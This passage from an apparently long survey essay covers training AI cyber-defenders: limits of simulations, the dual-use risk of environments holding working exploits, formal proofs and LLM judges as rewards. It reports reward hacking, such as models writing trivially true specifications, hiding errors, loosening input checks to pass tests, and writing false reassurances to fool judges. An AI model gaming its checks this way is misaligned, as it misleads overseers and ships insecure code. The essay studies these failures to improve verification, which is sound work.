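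Saghir also argues that simulations leave out details that real attackers can exploit. This is a smaller problem for software repair and code review, because a developer can run the real program in isolation. It is much more serious for network defence, where a simulation may have no employees who behave unpredictably. The fragile defenders in *TRIDENT* failed when only the attacker changed. The AI Cyber Challenge teams found real flaws, which is encouraging, but that contest already used real software rather than a simulation.

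The third limit is that the completeness of the defence depends on whether the attacker knows every attack. No experiment can remove this limit, but developers can measure part of the gap by keeping some kinds of real attack out of training and seeing how many the defender catches. Pahwa and colleagues found such outside tests essential, because the defender's reward kept rising even when the attacker had stopped improving.

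Real networks also keep changing, so a defence may become outdated. Developers can respond by rebuilding the training environments. Yang and colleagues can automatically produce new tasks from recent project histories every three months. But a developer would still need to pay for more training, and these experiments don't measure how quickly a trained defender gets worse.

The last limit is that people have to decide what the defender's reward should measure, and such choices can greatly change the result. In earlier experiments on simulated networks, described in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Offensive and Defensive Agents*, Shahid, Ishum and colleagues (2025) gave their attacker 100 points for a break-in and took away 80 for falling into a trap. Leaving aside small deductions for each action, an attack was worthwhile unless the chance of a trap was above 56%. With a penalty of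 only 10 points, that threshold would have been 91%. The researchers found that traps strongly discouraged attacks, but that finding depends on the penalty they chose.

Running real software removes some of this guesswork, because an attack either works or fails. But the reward can still be incomplete. Yang and colleagues don't check whether a repaired library keeps all its functions, so a reviewer could get credit for a repair that breaks one of them. Saghir concludes that this kind of training makes defence "measurably improvable, not verifiably complete", and the experiments support both parts of that conclusion.

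### Environments that also train attackers

A realistic defence environment has to contain attacks that work. Anyone who obtains the environment can reward attacks instead of defence. In *CyberForge*, for example, each task includes a flawed program and an input that triggers the flaw. A developer can train a defender by rewarding repairs, or an attacker by rewarding new inputs that trigger the flaw.

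The risk depends on whether the flaws in the training environment are planted or real. A planted flaw exists only in the altered copy, so nobody can use its exploit against the public, though a model could still learn general attack skills from it. An exploit for a recent real flaw is dangerous until people install the patch. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the organisers agreed to publish the planted flaws but reported the real ones privately. They withhold details of the real flaws until a patch is available or the usual 90 days have passed.

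Researchers have mostly chosen to publish. Yang and colleagues released every attack from their contest. Masukawa and colleagues released their attacking system and more than 13,000 recorded contests, arguing that criminals would develop such methods anyway and that secrecy would leave weak defences undiscovered. Their argument would be stronger if they had shown that this material could train a better defender, but they leave that to others. Lbath and colleagues say their inputs show that a flaw can be reached but don't take over a computer. This lowers the immediate danger, but the tasks are just as useful for learning to trigger flaws.

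A developer could instead keep the attacks on a private server, where outsiders submit a patch or detector and receive only a score. This would let many people train defenders without seeing the attacks, but it would make mistakes in the verifier harder to find. Ding and Wu, for example, audited CyberGym and could do so only because they could examine its tasks. A reasonable compromise would be to give independent auditors full access and everyone else only the scores.

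### Who pays and who gets access

Public money can pay for environments that no single company has a reason to share. DARPA and its health counterpart, ARPA-H, offered $29.5 million in contest prizes, and DARPA required finalists competing for the prizes to release their systems. DARPA said all seven systems would become open source, along with the challenges and other contest data. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave the finalists $350,000 in credits for their models. These sums are small compared with the $1 billion a year that Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on training environments.

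Publishing the tools did not ensure that people would use them. DARPA set aside another $1.4 million for finalists who found and fixed flaws in important software, and paid out $830,000 of it, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Theori, which finished third, had reached agreements with fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure. Some operators didn't understand how the tools would work in their systems, and others couldn't get permission to use them.

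AI companies also offer restricted access, as OpenAI does with Daybreak's separate tiers for repair and attack testing. Separate tiers work for users who only want to repair their own software, but are less suitable for training, because training a defender also requires attacks. A private scoring server could let users in the repair tier benefit from the attacks without receiving them.

Criminals can use open models instead of closed ones. In *CyberDual*, the open model GLM 5.3 almost never refused to attack and did at least as well as the closed models. If attackers already have such models, keeping defensive environments private prevents less harm. But it may still deny them the many tested tasks they would need to train a model that is better at attacking.

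Supporters of "defensive acceleration" want governments and companies to develop protective technology faster than threats grow. In *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, Moulange argues that attackers already have the advantage in biology, so a tool that helps attackers and defenders equally isn't enough. He favours tools that mainly help defenders, such as methods for tracing an engineered pathogen to the laboratory that made it.

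Moulange wants defenders to get new models first. He praises Google DeepMind's programme for trusted academic researchers and mentions OpenAI's plan to give approved institutions more helpful models for biology. But he says many of his colleagues in pandemic preparedness had received no special access from any major company. He asks developers to find out whether defenders want a tool before building it, and to run randomised trials of how much it helps them. Similar trials in computer security could compare how many flaws teams repair and how many intruders they catch with and without a model trained for defence.

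## Proofs and trained graders as checks on protective work

An AI defender trained on planted flaws and staged attacks practises only on examples that people were able to create. Formal proof avoids this limit because it can show that a program behaves correctly on every possible input. Developers use graders, often language models, to assess work that they can't check by running it or by proof, such as incident reports.

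### Proving a claim about every input

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates formal proof with a function that searches a list for a number x. The function starts at position i = 0. While i is smaller than n, the length of the list, it compares the number at position i with x. If they match, it returns i. Otherwise it adds 1 to i. Positions run from 0 to n − 1, so reading position n would read memory outside the list. In languages such as C, attackers can use such mistakes to steal data.

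No set of tests can cover every list. A program verifier instead relies on a fact that stays true however often the loop repeats, known as a loop invariant. Here the invariant is 0 ≤ i ≤ n, and the verifier checks three steps:

1. The invariant holds at the start, because i is 0 and no list has a negative length.
2. If it holds before a repetition, it holds afterwards. The loop continues only when i < n, so i + 1 is at most n.
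3. Every read is safe, because the function reads the list only when 0 ≤ i < n.

These steps cover lists of any length and contents. If the programmer had mistakenly let the loop run while i ≤ n, the function would still give the right answer whenever x was in the list, so tests of only those cases would miss the mistake. The verifier would reject the program, because i could equal n when the function reads the list.

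A program's specification is the formal statement of what it must guarantee. Ma and colleagues' specification also requires that if the function returns a position inside the list, x is at that position and at no earlier one.

A defender needs only one valid proof that a program meets its specification, just as an attacker needs only one working exploit. The proof may be hard to write, but software can check it automatically. It rules out every attack that depends on breaking the specification, including attacks nobody has thought of. The verifier can still reject a correct program whose invariants are missing or too weak, but these false negatives do less harm in training than false positives.

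### Proof as a reward

A model can cheat on a proof by making the claim easier to prove. In *Re:Form* (2025), a model had to write specifications for existing programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. It learned to write specifications so weak that they were trivially true, and the team had to add another reward to counter this.

Ma and colleagues instead fixed the specification in advance. Their audit checks that the model has returned the specification unchanged and has not made the verifier assume what the model was supposed to prove. The model also earns credit for the parts of a proof that succeed.

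| Attempt | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof of the original specification | 3 |
| Honest attempt that proves half of what it should | 0.5 |
| Complete proof of an altered specification | 0 |
| No attempt submitted | −1.5 |
| "Proof" that assumes what it should show | −2 or less |

The team trained Qwen models with up to 35 billion parameters to write both a program and its proof. On Dafny programs held out of training, the success rate rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. A second model that only completed proofs contributed 4.8 points of that gain. With a pass-or-fail reward, the rate reached only 71.0%, because most early attempts failed and gave the model nothing to learn from. Supervised training on known proofs reached only 53.2%, although in the attack experiments supervised training had helped more than RL.

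The training also helped with ordinary repairs. The share of the model's patches for real Python projects that passed the projects' hidden tests rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. These results are strong evidence that a protective task can have a fast, exact reward and that models learn well from it.

### How much verified software AI can write

In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), language models had to write programs that a verifier would accept as meeting a given specification. They succeeded on 82.2% of tasks in Dafny, 44.2% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 26.8% in Lean, which mathematicians also use to check proofs. On an easier test, where models only had to restore missing parts of Dafny proofs, the best score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in 2025. The tasks stayed the same, so *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) attributes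 the rise to better models.

Verified software used to be rare mainly because people had to write the proofs by hand. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that general coding agents can now write whole proofs, with better results than systems built for the purpose.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used such agents on xv6, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls memory, files and hardware). The kernel has 6,657 lines of code, and its proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 per line of code. The project took 102 days and uncovered 11 bugs in xv6.

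The resulting theorem covers power failures, interruptions by other devices and several processors running at once. For example, if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only those words or one of a few listed error messages. The researchers didn't have to read the proof, because a program checked it. But they designed the overall approach, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

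Machine-checked proof has also advanced quickly in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about the limits of approximate solutions, and a version for Lean (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026).

In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build larger software projects, made of several connected modules, and prove them correct. They found that current agents "still fall short".

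### What a proof leaves out

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, so a weak specification can let a faulty program pass. If the search function only had to avoid reading outside the list, a function that ignored the list and always returned 0 would pass. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes similar failures in security software that AI agents wrote and proved. One encoder for an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers worked with only one set of parameters. Another program swapped elements when deriving an encryption key, yet passed every proof check.

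*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) studied the problem on 500 real issues from Python projects. Claude Opus 4.8's patches passed the hidden tests for 85.0% of the issues. Other models then searched for inputs on which each patch gave a wrong result and the developers' patch did not. After this search, only 58.2% of the issues still had a patch that passed, so almost a third of the apparent successes were faulty.

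Opus 4.8 resolved about 95% of the issues when it was given a correct specification. Part of the gain came from learning where to make the change, since that information alone raised the score to 88.2%. Writing its own specification brought no clear improvement. Only 56% of its specifications passed an audit, and most of those that failed left out some required behaviour. Language models did the auditing, so these figures are approximate, but they suggest that models are now much better at meeting a specification than at deciding what the specification should include.

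Ye and colleagues let agents prove that a specification was impossible to satisfy, which exposed errors while the team was building the benchmark. Such proofs catch contradictory specifications but not ones that require too little.

A proof also depends on assumptions about the hardware. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the formal processor model they had based their work on. Their theorem doesn't guarantee that the system will ever respond, or that one program can't obtain another's secret data. And no proof about a kernel will stop an employee from giving a password to a caller pretending to be from the IT department.

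Old software is also hard to verify, mostly because of its size. The xv6 project shows that existing code can be proved correct even if its developers did not design it for verification. But at 240 lines of proof per line of code, a million-line program would need 240 million lines of proof, and later changes to the program could require changes to the proof.

In *SWE-Proof*, Ma and colleagues reduced this work by proving only the functions that a patch adds or changes and assuming the others behave as described. Their method also worked on 242 of 266 larger tasks, in a set where the average patch adds or changes 146 lines. They tested the assumptions on many inputs, but those tests can miss an unusual input that breaks one.

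Some goals have no formal definition. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues mention security weaknesses such as missing warnings, which depend on how a person understands what is on the screen. Nobody has formally defined an honest chatbot or a sound safety assessment either, so developers have to rely on judgement for such work.

### Rubrics and language-model judges

A grader usually follows a rubric, a list of criteria that good work should meet. *From SFT to RL* (2026) describes one for models that analyse code for flaws, with criteria based on the known answer. When developers have already repaired the code, the grading model checks whether the analysis avoids reporting the old flaw, identifies the code that fixed it and explains correctly why the fix works.

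Xiaomi combined rubrics with tests when it trained MiMo-V2.6. For some coding tasks, an agent studied several attempts and wrote one rubric for the quality of the solution and another for how the model had worked, such as whether it had checked the effects of its changes. The reward was

R = test result × solution score × behaviour score

The test result is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Suppose one attempt passes with rubric scores of 0.9 and 0.8, so its reward is 1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A second passes with scores of 0.6 and 0.5 and earns 0.30. A third gets perfect rubric scores but fails the tests, so it earns nothing. The grader can therefore rank working programs, but good presentation cannot earn a reward for a program that fails.

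During training on its other coding tasks, Xiaomi used a grader that compared attempts with each other. Models trained without this grader increasingly hid errors, loosened checks on program input and changed settings just to pass the tests. Loose input checks can let attackers in, so a reward based only on tests could make a model's code less secure. Models trained with the grader tended to write smaller, more precise patches.

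An incident report cannot be tested as a program can, but if the attack was staged, a developer can check the report against known facts. The developer could withhold the reward unless the report names the account that the attacker stole and the machine where the attack began, and then use a rubric to score the explanation and the advice.

### How often judges are wrong

Model judges are most accurate when they only have to compare an answer with a known one. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a model judged whether reported flaws matched known ones and agreed with two security researchers on 48 of 50. In *VulInstruct* (2025), GPT-5 assessed analyses of software flaws and disagreed with human evaluators on 9 of 50, partly because some flaws were labelled vaguely or incorrectly. If each judge erred equally often on good and bad work, their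 signals (1 − a − b, where a and b are the two error rates) would be 0.92 and 0.64.

Using several language-model judges may not make grading more accurate. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues cite Deininger and Slany's *Fixing, breaking, or faking it?* (2026), a study of AI-written security patches, as evidence that such judges can give the same verdicts even when checks that run the code contradict them. A developer who averaged their scores would get a steadier score but could still reward bad patches.

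*SecProbe* (2026) had a model grade each patch twice and sent the patch to a security expert when the two scores differed by more than 20 points. Experts judged 29 of the 41 patches they reviewed to be incomplete. They also found 8 incomplete patches among 100 that had passed the tests. The true number could be higher, because no expert looked at patches on which both gradings made the same mistake.

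Tests can be wrong too, so the judge isn't always at fault when the two disagree. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes two repairs for a crash in PHP's range() function, which produces a sequence of values. Both stop the crash and pass PHP's older tests, but one also rejects valid requests that combine a number with a digit written as text. A test that PHP's developers added with their own repair detects the difference.

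Judges can be more useful when they have evidence from running the program. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) gave a judge the results of running each PoC on three versions of the software. In one case, the repaired version still contained a related bug, so CyberGym's rule would have rejected the PoC, but the judge correctly accepted it. Such judges may still be too inconsistent to supply rewards, which is why Xiaomi rejected them.

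Human graders also need clear criteria. *Towards A Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) argues that test results often don't show whether a patch is good enough for real use. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that people who rated patches independently had an agreement score of only 0.31, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. With a shared rubric, pairs of raters reached 0.53 to 0.84. Expert time spent on a rubric can improve both human and automatic grading.

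### Learning to please the judge

A judge's mistakes may become more common during RL, as the model learns to exploit them. A false reassurance may be enough to mislead some judges. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), models reviewed answers that relied on rules that had since been replaced. When a status line falsely listed an old rule as still in force, one model's detection rate fell from 41% to 7%, while another's hardly changed, from 32% to 31%. The comparison covered only nine rules, too few for a firm conclusion. But if a judge trusts such statements, a model could learn to write "all stolen passwords replaced and checked" in every incident report, whether or not it was true.

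Developers can make the judge harder to mislead by giving it the logs and a copy of the repaired server, so that it doesn't have to rely on the report. They can also include reports with known mistakes throughout training to test whether the judge still detects them. Experts should also check some of the highest-scoring reports, because a model that has learned to write what the judge rewards will produce many of them.

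### The best available check for each task

The table covers the cost of building or running each check, with rough estimates where no study gives a figure.

| Protective task | Best available verifier | Remaining error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a software flaw | Run the PoC and compare the crash with the known flaw | A different flaw causes a similar crash | Seconds per check |
| Repair a flaw | Variations on the attack, ordinary inputs and the developers' tests | The cause remains in a case that nobody tried | About 20 minutes of computing per flaw, plus a correct repair prepared by an expert |
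| Write new critical code | Formal proof | The specification asks for too little | 102 days for xv6's 6,657 lines |
| Detect a known attack | Replay logs of the attack and of ordinary activity | A variation gets past | Little computing, but staff must record fresh attacks |
| Find an intruder in a live network | Decoys, with staged attacks for practice | A careful intruder avoids the decoys | Cheap to set up, but someone must investigate every alarm |
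| Clean up after an attack | Carry out the plan on a copy of the server and test it | The attacker left a way in that the tests don't cover | Minutes to hours per plan |
| Write an incident report | Known facts from a staged attack, multiplied by a rubric score | The judge rewards confident wording | A small fee per report, plus expert checks on a sample |
| Screen DNA orders | Lists of known dangerous sequences | An unfamiliar design is missing from the lists | Under a second per answer |
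| Develop a vaccine | Laboratory tests, then clinical trials | Rare side effects | Usually years |
| Test an AI model for dangerous abilities | Hard tasks with automatic scores | The testers fail to bring out an ability | Days of work with full access to the model |
| Audit an AI model for hidden faults | Models with planted faults, mixed with healthy ones | Natural faults are subtler | Extra training for each planted fault |
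| Review a safety assessment | Several experts with a shared rubric | The experts overlook the same danger | Hours to days of expert time |
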